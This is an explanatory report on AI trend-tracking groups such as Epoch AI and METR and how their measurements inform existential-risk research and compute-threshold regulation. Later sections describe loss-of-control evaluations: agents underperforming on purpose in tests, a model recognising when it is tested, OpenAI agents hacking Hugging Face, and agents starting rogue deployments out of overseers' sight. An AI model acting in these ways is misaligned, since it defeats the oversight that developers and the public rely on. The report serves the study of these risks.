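# How organisations that track and forecast AI trends relate to existential risk research

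## The organisations and the questions they are asked to inform

Several research groups measure how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing, or forecast its progress, and publish their findings. They count the chips that developers buy, test new models on set tasks, and ask experts and experienced forecasters when they expect particular milestones. This report calls these groups "trend trackers". Governments, companies and journalists use the findings for many purposes. One of the more contested uses is in the debate over whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe.

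### Six trend trackers

AI Impacts is the oldest of the six main groups. Katja Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, according to the *AI Impacts* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members give priority to AI risk. AI Impacts publishes surveys, research reports and a wiki for AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers. Its stated aim is a better understanding of the likely effects of human-level AI.

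Metaculus started in November 2015. The EA Forum lists its founders as the space scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright. Users post predictions on the site and build a reputation for accuracy, and Metaculus combines their predictions into a joint forecast. By November 2025 the site held about 1.9 million predictions. AI is only one of its subjects. Metaculus describes its mission as building "epistemic infrastructure" for understanding and navigating the world's most important challenges.

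Epoch AI began as a lockdown project. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, recounts how Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student in Aberdeen, noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos began searching hundreds of papers for the data and training compute used for each significant model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Volunteers joined in 2021, the group's paper on compute trends found a wide audience in early 2022, and Epoch AI was founded that April. It now keeps databases on models, chips, data centres and investment, runs its own tests of new models, and forecasts AI's economic effects. Epoch AI says it exists to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective".

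METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to the Wikipedia article *METR*, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to form the team. In December 2023 the team announced that it was becoming a separate nonprofit under its present name. METR measures what AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer) can do unaided, and also reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. It says it studies these agents to understand "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them".

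The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is as interested in the science of prediction as in AI. Tegan (2022) introduced it in December 2022 in *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)*. Its chief scientist was Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting. The team had just run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which over 200 subject experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century and made numerical forecasts of them. In November 2025, FRI introduced a standing panel of experts on AI. FRI states in *About FRI* that its purpose is to improve decisions on high-stakes issues, and it lists bioweapons and nuclear risk alongside AI.

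The youngest is the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo set up after he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. Its founding date is uncertain; the Wikipedia article *AI Futures Project* gives October 2024 in one place and 2025 in another. The project is best known for its scenarios, which are long, step-by-step narratives of how the next years might go. It also builds quantitative forecasting models and runs wargames for decision-makers. *AI 2040*, which announces its latest scenario, describes the project's mission as helping to "make AGI go well". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

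### What existential risk research asks

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not meet the definition of existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship could meet it without killing anyone, if AI made the regime impossible to overthrow and it closed off most of what people might otherwise have achieved.

Researchers who study AI as a source of existential risk ask whether and when anyone will build very capable AI, whether such systems would act against human interests, whether people could stop them if they did, and what would reduce the danger. METR's main concern covers most of these questions. It worries that humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people across the board and that pursue goals that conflict with humanity's. METR thinks this could happen without anyone wanting it, since decision-makers might miss the danger,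 or see it and fail to coordinate, and events could then move too fast for a response.

Loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' or users' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop, falls far short of existential catastrophe. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI agents had behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was serious, but nobody considered it an existential catastrophe. People who worry about existential risk see such episodes as small versions of what they fear, though there is disagreement about whether these episodes are evidence for the larger danger.

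Organisations that track AI trends can help most with questions about whether and when advanced AI will arrive. AI Impacts lists questions about timelines, how much warning people would get before disruptive change, and whether human-level AI would tend to pursue particular goals, so its questions cover a good part of the risk researchers' agenda. METR first studied capabilities and has more recently begun to study whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether people could detect and contain them. Epoch's databases contain a great deal of information about the inputs to AI but very little about what goals an AI system would pursue.

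### Four kinds of claim

Much confusion in this area comes from treating four kinds of claim as one: measurements of current conditions, forecasts of later ones, estimates of the probability of serious harm, and recommendations about what people should do. Arguments usually go through them in that order, so it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. The growth of computing power for AI illustrates where each kind of claim ends and the next begins.

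Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Even this measurement requires deciding how to express very different chips in one unit. The same newsletter introduces a new index for inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) because raw arithmetic speed can badly understate improvements in inference.

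**Forecast.** If the additions keep doubling every nine months, they will double four times in three years, to sixteen times today's level. This projection assumes that factories, power stations and investors will keep pace, which the measurement cannot establish. Forecasting what AI will be able to do requires a further assumption about how much capability extra computing power adds. Epoch's staff sometimes state such conditions openly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion for the number of AI agents that could soon exist, and says this assumes they run on cheap models.

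These assumptions leave room for very different forecasts, as Epoch's own early work shows. One of its models gave a 50% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2033. When Henshall reported this in 2024, the personal predictions of Epoch's team, who worked from the same database, ranged from a decade away to a century away. Measurements of AI capabilities over time leave the same gap between the data and the conclusions drawn from it. METR's original work found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI manages on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He mostly objected to inferring real-world performance from the benchmark, and he credited METR with understanding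 the problem.

**Risk estimate.** Suppose the forecast were certain. It would still not say whether things end badly, and the AI Futures Project's first scenario is a good illustration. As the AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises it, the scenario has AI agents on the rise by 2026, the complete automation of coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, late that year. Then the story splits. One branch ends with AI taking over and the other in a qualified utopia. To turn a forecast like that into a probability, someone has to supply at least two more numbers:

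P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI is built) × P(it acts against human interests, given that it is built) × P(people fail to stop it before the damage is permanent, given both)

Take some invented figures. A person who puts the three terms at 80%, 25% and 30% gets a risk of 6%. Another who agrees about the 80% but puts the other two at 2% and 5% gets just under 0.1%, a difference of 75 times. No chart of computing capacity could settle their disagreement, because they do not disagree about computing capacity. (The terms are not wholly separate, though. If AI arrives sooner, people have had less time to learn how to control it, so a trend can push up the later terms as well as the first.)

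The Forecasting Research Institute asks people directly for their probabilities of catastrophe. At its launch, it also planned to build "AI-risk conditional trees" with experts to find leading indicators of increased risk. Experts would estimate how much their probability of catastrophe would change if some nearer event happened. Their answers would make the assumed link between that event and catastrophe explicit, although the link would still rest on their judgment.

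*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) The coalition would set FLOP thresholds, which are limits on the computation used in training, and track chips to verify compliance. The agreement would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

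Someone who estimates the risk at 6% could still reject this agreement, perhaps because they expect cheating, while someone who estimates it at 0.1% could accept it because of what is at stake. Moving from a risk estimate to a recommendation assumes that the measure would work, that it would not create worse dangers, and that the safety is worth the benefits people give up or postpone, which is a value judgement. It also assumes that training compute remains a fair proxy for danger. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. To the extent that this comes from more efficient models rather than cheaper chips, a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models every year.

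Lawmakers have already adopted milder measures of this kind. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, both set thresholds of training compute above which stricter rules applied. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, told Henshall that Epoch's database had been an invaluable resource for policymakers working on such rules. Heim belonged to Epoch's founding group, so he has an interest in the matter, but his basic point seems right, because legislators who want to set a threshold in FLOP need to know how much compute was used to train existing models.

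The AI Futures Project has published both forecasts and recommendations, and has been fairly careful to label them. *AI 2027* states that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims for predictive accuracy. In its successor, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as what should happen, without claiming that it will.

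### A shared origin

Trackers' data fit readily into arguments about existential risk, partly because several of the groups came out of the community that makes those arguments. When Epoch launched in 2022, its founders wanted to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They regarded these as core questions for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers working on AI strategy. They announced the group on the EA Forum and named Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety and forecasting work, among their close collaborators. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, advised them.

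METR's link to AI safety is more direct still, since it began as ARC Evals, part of an AI safety organisation. AI Impacts is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some people have also been involved with more than one organisation. Christiano co-founded AI Impacts and later housed ARC Evals. Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts before joining OpenAI, and Tegan McCaslin contributed to AI Impacts before joining FRI's core team. Metaculus is somewhat less closely connected to the others, although Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Platform Development 2024* (2024) gives better forecasts on AI and biosecurity as a reason for funding it.

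This helps explain why Epoch's founders started with training compute and why METR chose to test whether agents can work without human help, though it doesn't make a count of chips wrong. Researchers with other worries, such as wages or discrimination, might have started elsewhere.

Since then the groups have come to disagree about what a tracker should do for its readers. Epoch wants to provide facts that anyone reasoning seriously about AI can start from, whatever their politics. METR takes measurements to judge whether developers are heading for a catastrophe, and to warn people while there is time to act. The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasters who see a disaster coming should also propose a way to avoid it. Some critics argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably enough for governments to act on it. Others fear that publishing capability trends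 encourages companies to race, which increases the danger.

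## The case for measuring without taking a side

Epoch AI has an explicit policy of measuring AI without telling anyone what to do about it. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, explained the policy in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025). By default, he writes, most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology, while legislators, journalists, outside researchers and companies in other industries get a limited and late view of it. These outsiders will make important decisions about AI regardless, and Sevilla believes they will make better ones, on average, if they know more.

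He says "on average" because he expects to disagree with some of the decisions that Epoch's work informs, but he thinks the work is worth doing anyway. Epoch therefore takes no position on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and its staff disagree on the question. It will take on projects that happen to speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It makes no official policy recommendations, though it encourages staff to give their personal opinions.

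A good practical argument for this restraint is that both sides are more likely to trust the figures. If a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development reports that training compute is growing fourfold a year, opponents of a pause have a reason to distrust the figure before they look at it, and the two sides end up arguing about the source. If both sides accept the figure, they can at least argue about what follows from it.

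Some evidence suggests this works. Sevilla has pointed out that both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series, rely heavily on Epoch's research, although he disagrees with both. Epoch's former staff have also gone on to very different work. Of its co-founders, Marius Hobbhahn left to start the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, while Tamay Besiroglu left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to automate work.

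An outside group may also see some things that AI companies miss. In episode 37 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP, 2024), Sevilla said that companies concentrate on the details while Epoch looks at the field as a whole. He would like to know more of the details that companies have about their own models. But somebody has to put the separate pieces together, and a company has less reason to do this for everyone else.

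The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a person who decides alone and maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. This strongly supports the premise that more evidence improves decisions, but it does not cover rivals who react to one another, which is one reason critics charge that Epoch's work speeds up AI. Sevilla told AXRP that it probably does to some extent, and that he sees this as a trade-off against a better-prepared public.

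### What Sevilla has said about risk

*What is Epoch?* contains no policy on discussing existential risk. Sevilla had addressed that subject earlier and more personally, in an online discussion that Jonathan Claybrough started. Claybrough had heard people from Epoch talk at length on its podcast about AI replacing human workers within five to ten years, and he objected that they never hinted at the dangers. (He wrote between 17 January and 28 March 2025. Those are the dates of the first two episodes of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, and he called the first one the latest.)

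Sevilla said that Epoch's management had chosen not to talk about risk publicly or work on measuring it, though he was speaking for himself and warned that other managers might not endorse his account. He gave three reasons. People at Epoch held different beliefs about AI risk, which made it difficult to speak from a consensus. Talking about risk would also alienate audiences who doubted it. And the evidence was not strong enough for Epoch's managers to feel comfortable writing about it.

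Some people had told Sevilla they hoped Epoch would build its influence first and speak publicly about AI risk later, a strategy he was uncomfortable with. He wrote that readers should expect the amount Epoch said about risk to stay about the same as its influence grew, although it might say more if it found more evidence of risk or built better tools for discussing it.

His own view of the risk has shifted over time. In the AXRP interview, published in October 2024, he described himself as very confused about how fast AI should advance. Some days he thought society would be better off with more time, and other days he thought people should take the risk, partly because more capable AI might help solve the problem of controlling it. He found loss of control harder to think about than other risks, but governments had responded to the short-term risks better than he expected.

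By early 2025 he reported that he had drifted towards scepticism over the previous two years. He attributed this to society's reaction to AI, to taking part in several risk evaluations, and to AI having developed more gradually than he had expected ten years before. He still took the risks seriously, and he ran Epoch in large part because he wanted clarity about them. But he worried less about a violent AI takeover than about concentration in AI development and how ordinary humans would keep their wealth in the very long term. He leaned towards slightly faster development, in part so that he, his parents and his friends could benefit. He said this made him nervous because he regarded his beliefs as brittle. That April he put the probability that AI turns out to be net bad for humans at 15%.

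The 15% covers any outcome in which AI leaves people worse off on balance, even if the damage isn't permanent, so it is not an estimate of existential risk. Sevilla has doubts about a violent takeover, but he could still see some existential risk, because a permanent concentration of power would count too.

An organisation's measurements can be impartial even if its director has opinions. A better test of impartiality is whether someone with the opposite opinions would get the same numbers, and measurements of training compute come fairly close to passing it.

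### From a compute estimate to a law

Epoch AI lists more than 3,200 machine learning systems in its database of models, the earliest from 1950. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch's staff have to estimate it. One method is to count the operations that the training must have required. For the usual kind of language model the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The six comes from two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, plus about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the parameters.

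The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, for anyone to estimate its training compute both ways. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that speed, roughly what Meta reported, the estimate is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The second estimate is about 16% higher, a small gap given that training compute varies between models by many factors of ten. The calculations are the same whether or not the person doing them supports a pause in AI development.

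Compute is harder to estimate when a developer keeps its figures secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Epoch then relies on press reports, what is known about the company's chips, or how the model performs compared with models whose compute is public. Epoch has also begun using satellite images and permits to track the construction of large data centres, according to its *Impact Report 2025*. It grades its entries by how uncertain they are. It gives a "confident" estimate a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value. The factor is 10 for a "likely" estimate and about 30 for a "speculative" one.

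The EU's AI Act uses the same quantity. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe the two methods above as ways for developers to estimate their own compute.

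President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Sevilla told AXRP that he didn't know how officials had chosen the number. His "big suspicion" was that they had looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had reached but that companies might try to reach within a year. Epoch's figures are consistent with this, though they don't show what the officials did. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, one of the largest models of the time, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At the fourfold annual growth that Sevilla cited, training compute would rise from that level to 10^26 in about 14 months.

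Two governments set thresholds for training compute that differed by a factor of ten. The European threshold covered models of GPT-4's size that people were already using, while the American one did not yet cover any model. Neither threshold follows from the data, because the choice depends on how a government weighs the burden of regulating harmless models against the danger of missing a harmful one. This counts in Epoch's favour, because officials who wanted different things found the same measurements useful.

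A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. With fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that it believed to be above 10^25 FLOP, and during 2024 developers had announced roughly two such models a month. If that rate continued, the total would have passed 60 by October 2026, though secrecy makes an exact count impossible. Sevilla writes that Epoch might comment on policy by estimating how many developers a threshold would affect and pointing out that lawmakers who want to keep the scope narrow will have to raise it. Epoch would leave the choice of scope to the lawmakers.

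This success is awkward because a tracker that publishes a good series on one quantity makes it easier to regulate than quantities nobody has measured as well, whatever the tracker thinks about regulation. Sevilla told AXRP that compute is a natural lever for governments because it is important for AI development, people can quantify it, and governments can deny people access to it. Epoch has done a good deal to make it easy to quantify. The AI Act also lists other signs of systemic risk, such as benchmark results and numbers of users, but only training compute automatically triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

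Compute data also reach governments through broader reviews of the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel had representatives from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report covers what AI can do and how that might change, what risks it poses, and how people might manage them. Trackers such as Epoch supply material for the part on capabilities, which covers the exponential growth of computing power since 2012. The experts also use other evidence to assess the risks, and leave specific policy recommendations to governments.

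Epoch's position depends on a division of labour. If a large and varied group of experts judges the risk, it is much less important for the people who count FLOP to judge it too.

### Arbiter, broker or advocate

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists that help show what Epoch does and doesn't offer. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how anyone uses them. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers without telling them what to prefer. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice by arguing for a particular course of action. An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to widen the choice, or at least clarify it, by laying out the options and what each would do.

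Despite its commitment to neutrality, Epoch is mostly an arbiter and only occasionally a broker. It prefers to work with organisations that make important decisions about AI, especially governments, and it has repeatedly done research for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its comment about raising the threshold is a small example of brokering. Acting fully as an honest broker on AI risk would mean comparing compute thresholds with licensing, liability rules, a pause and doing nothing, and discussing how each might change the chance of a catastrophe.

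Pielke thinks an arbiter's answers are enough when people share a goal and the facts can settle what to do. He imagines a tornado approaching a room full of people, who all want to survive and mainly need to know where it is heading. He contrasts this with abortion, where no amount of research would produce agreement. AI risk has elements of both. Almost everyone would want to know if loss of control were imminent, and would probably agree to prevent it. They would not agree on how much risk to accept for earlier medical advances, and Sevilla's remark about his parents shows how personal that judgement can be.

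Pielke is most critical of what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which experts claim to be reporting only the science while using it to advance a policy. Sevilla's conduct is fairly good evidence that Epoch doesn't do this. He stated his leanings openly, including ones that many of his readers disliked. He also turned down the proposal to gain influence as a neutral source and then use it to warn about risk, which would have been a clear case of stealth advocacy.

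The worry about alienating sceptics is harder to defend, because it concerns Epoch's audience and not whether the risk is real. A research group that leaves out a subject to keep its readers is managing what they hear, even if it has no policy in mind. Pielke's term doesn't quite fit such a group, but the group isn't simply reporting its findings either.

### How much evidence is enough

Management judged that the evidence on risk was too weak. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that such judgements cannot be purely scientific. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. He pointed out that people rightly demand much more certainty from a test of whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than from a test of whether a batch of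 belt buckles is defective. Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

A little decision theory shows how this applies to warnings. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of failing to warn about a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real. Warning is the better choice if

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, a warning is worth giving when the probability of the danger is above 50%. If missing the danger is 99 times worse, a warning is worth giving above 1%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to speak. A group that requires strong evidence before it discusses an existential risk is treating false alarms as quite harmful. That judgement about harm may well be sensible for Epoch, which would lose much of its usefulness if readers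 stopped trusting it.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide when to act. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 10% must still accept that 10% is the right figure.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make well before anyone calculates a probability. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Counting the doubtful growths as malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them as benign makes it look safer and risks harming the public.

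Some compute estimates leave it unclear whether a model exceeds a regulatory threshold. Suppose Epoch puts a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, with a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve when measured in orders of magnitude, the model has about a 31% chance of exceeding the threshold. A count based on central estimates would leave it out, but a regulator worried about missing dangerous models might want it included. With several such models, the total would depend noticeably on which policy the counter adopted.

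Jeffrey's advice works quite well for the estimates Epoch publishes. Epoch grades their uncertainty, so readers who dislike one cut-off can apply another. They cannot do the same for existential risk, because Epoch publishes no probability or range for it. Withholding even a rough estimate is defensible, but it leaves readers with Epoch's view of how much evidence is enough.

A more modest form of neutrality can survive this argument. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas holds that values may properly help scientists decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but that scientists must not treat their values as reasons to believe a finding. Epoch can follow that rule, and Sevilla's commitment to report the data without tailoring them to a narrative is much the same. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* makes a stronger claim, "We study facts without an agenda", but somebody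 at Epoch has to decide which facts to study and when the evidence is good enough to publish.

### What readers make of silence

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Claybrough was worrying too much. He doubted that mentioning risk on Epoch's podcast would change many minds, because most listeners probably knew the arguments already. He also thought it would be annoying and preachy if everything made by people concerned about AI risk had to bring up the subject. In his view, Epoch could do good by informing people about where AI was likely to go, without explicitly discussing risk.

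Another participant in the discussion agreed that not every episode had to mention risk but found it strange never to mention it. They argued that listeners would conclude that these well-informed people weren't very worried, and that there was no need for listeners to worry either. Someone else replied that plenty of other well-informed people say publicly that they are worried, so listeners would notice that experts disagree and might look into the question themselves.

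Nanda's reply is convincing about the podcast but less so about Epoch's databases and reports, which Sevilla says reach policymakers and journalists as well as AI developers. Many of these readers will never have heard the arguments about AI risk in any detail. But few people expect a table of training runs to include an opinion about human extinction, so the lack of one shouldn't affect them much.

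How much silence misleads readers depends on why they think an organisation is silent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Epoch's researchers are seriously worried about risk, and guesses that worried researchers would keep quiet about it 30% of the time and unworried ones 90% of the time. If Epoch says nothing, the reader should lower the estimate to 25%. If the reader then learns that Epoch keeps quiet whatever its researchers think, the silence is no longer evidence either way, and the estimate should return to 50%.

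The objection is therefore much stronger when readers don't know about the policy of silence. Sevilla did explain the policy, but in an informal comment that most users of Epoch's data will never see. *What is Epoch?*, which came out a few months later, was the obvious place to repeat the explanation, and a couple of sentences would have been enough. Sevilla wrote there about policy recommendations and the staff's differences over AI, but not about the decision to stay silent on risk.

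Epoch's staff are free to speak for themselves, but this helps only if those who speak are typical. Sevilla thought that the more charismatic and outspoken people at Epoch tended to be more sceptical of risk than their colleagues, though nobody there dismissed it. If the public hears mostly from them and nothing from the organisation, it may think Epoch as a whole is less worried than it is.

Sevilla offered the podcast itself as an example of the communication on risk that people should expect. Near the end, the speakers discussed how the share of the economy that biological humans own might shrink over time, a question Epoch had studied and answered with moderate confidence. He pointed out that a shrinking human share is compatible with both an AI takeover and a peaceful transition to a society that AI dominates. Listeners will probably take the discussion as a warning if they already fear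 a takeover, but may take it as a remark about economics if they have never considered the possibility.

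## The case for measuring in order to judge catastrophic risk

Epoch AI and METR together built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can now complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Epoch can publish a result like that and let readers decide what it means, but METR also used it as evidence about whether AI companies could lose control of their own agents.

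METR thinks measurement should lead to this sort of judgement. In late 2025 METR, in its *Progress Report* (2025), set itself the goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control. Capability tests would supply part of the evidence, and METR would ask the companies for the rest. Its president, Chris Painter, has called METR "humanity's preparedness team" and says it is accountable to the public, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

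Organisations that measure AI systems have a good practical reason to judge how dangerous those systems are as well. Much of the important evidence, such as the behaviour of unreleased models, stays inside AI companies. If outsiders who have seen it publish only test scores, the developer is the only informed party telling the public how dangerous its systems are.

METR judges whether particular AI systems could cause a catastrophe now or in the coming months, and usually expresses its judgements in words such as "low" or "plausible". These judgements are much narrower than a p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

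### From a test result to a judgement of risk

Evaluators describe how a catastrophe might happen and list the abilities an AI system would need to cause it. They then test the best available model for those abilities. They have to give it good tools and plenty of attempts, so that a failure reflects the model and not the set-up, and they have to check that it isn't underperforming on purpose. If the model falls far short on any of the necessary abilities, it cannot cause that catastrophe, regardless of its goals or how careless the company is.

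Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues describe this as an argument from inability in *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that their systems are safe. A narrower version of the earlier formula for the risk of catastrophe shows why it is so convenient:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, given that it is able) × P(safeguards fail, given that it tries)

If evaluators put the first term at 0.5%, the risk from this route is at most 0.5%, whatever the other two terms are. But if a later model raises the first term to 90%, the ceiling is too high to be reassuring, and estimating the risk requires knowing the other two terms, which capability tests and trends do not measure.

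Trend data are most useful while the inability argument still holds, because they suggest when it will stop holding. Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and evaluators think a dangerous action would take the equivalent of 40. The gap is a factor of 20, or about 4.3 doublings. It would close in about 30 months at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, or in about 17 months if the doubling time were four months. Both estimates rest on the big assumption that task length is the main obstacle. Evaluators also need a margin for the models a company will train before the next evaluation, so METR's August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 also considered near-future models.

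Once a model can do something dangerous, the case that it is safe has to rest on how it behaves and what would stop it. Evaluators have to study what agents do when nobody has told them to misbehave, what their training rewarded, and whether staff would notice a problem and shut the agents down.

Evidence about models' behaviour can also become harder to interpret as they become more capable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model performed about as well as its predecessor on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, but it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better then than at other times, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

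### What developers' policies now promise

Many developers have built this reasoning into their safety policies through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires extra safeguards. METR, then called ARC Evals, contributed in September 2023 by describing the basic components of such policies and explaining why it found them promising, according to its *Updates*. It has since advised developers on writing them. METR has analysed twelve published policies and lists capability thresholds among their common elements, along with protection against model theft and limits on how the model is used.

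How much a threshold constrains a developer depends on what the developer has promised to do when a model reaches it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its own models.

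OpenAI's thresholds don't automatically stop a release either. According to thezvi, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Companies do sometimes slow down, but their policies don't guarantee that they will. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a wave of incidents.

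These changes make outside judgement more important. Under a strict pause rule, an outsider mainly had to check whether a model had crossed a line and whether the safeguards were ready. Now an outsider has to check the company's whole argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

METR has done this for Anthropic several times, and has not always agreed. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research and development (R&D), the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially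 before automating it fully.

METR reviewed Anthropic's next report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning has to come before the danger to be useful. A crossed threshold alone is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

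### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious assessment so far was a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

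METR assessed companies, whereas most earlier evaluations had assessed a single model just before its release. Assessing companies is a much better way to judge the risk of loss of control, because developers use their best agents internally before releasing them, and an agent that misbehaves inside a company can do harm even if it is never released.

METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to the three terms of the formula above.

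METR assessed agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

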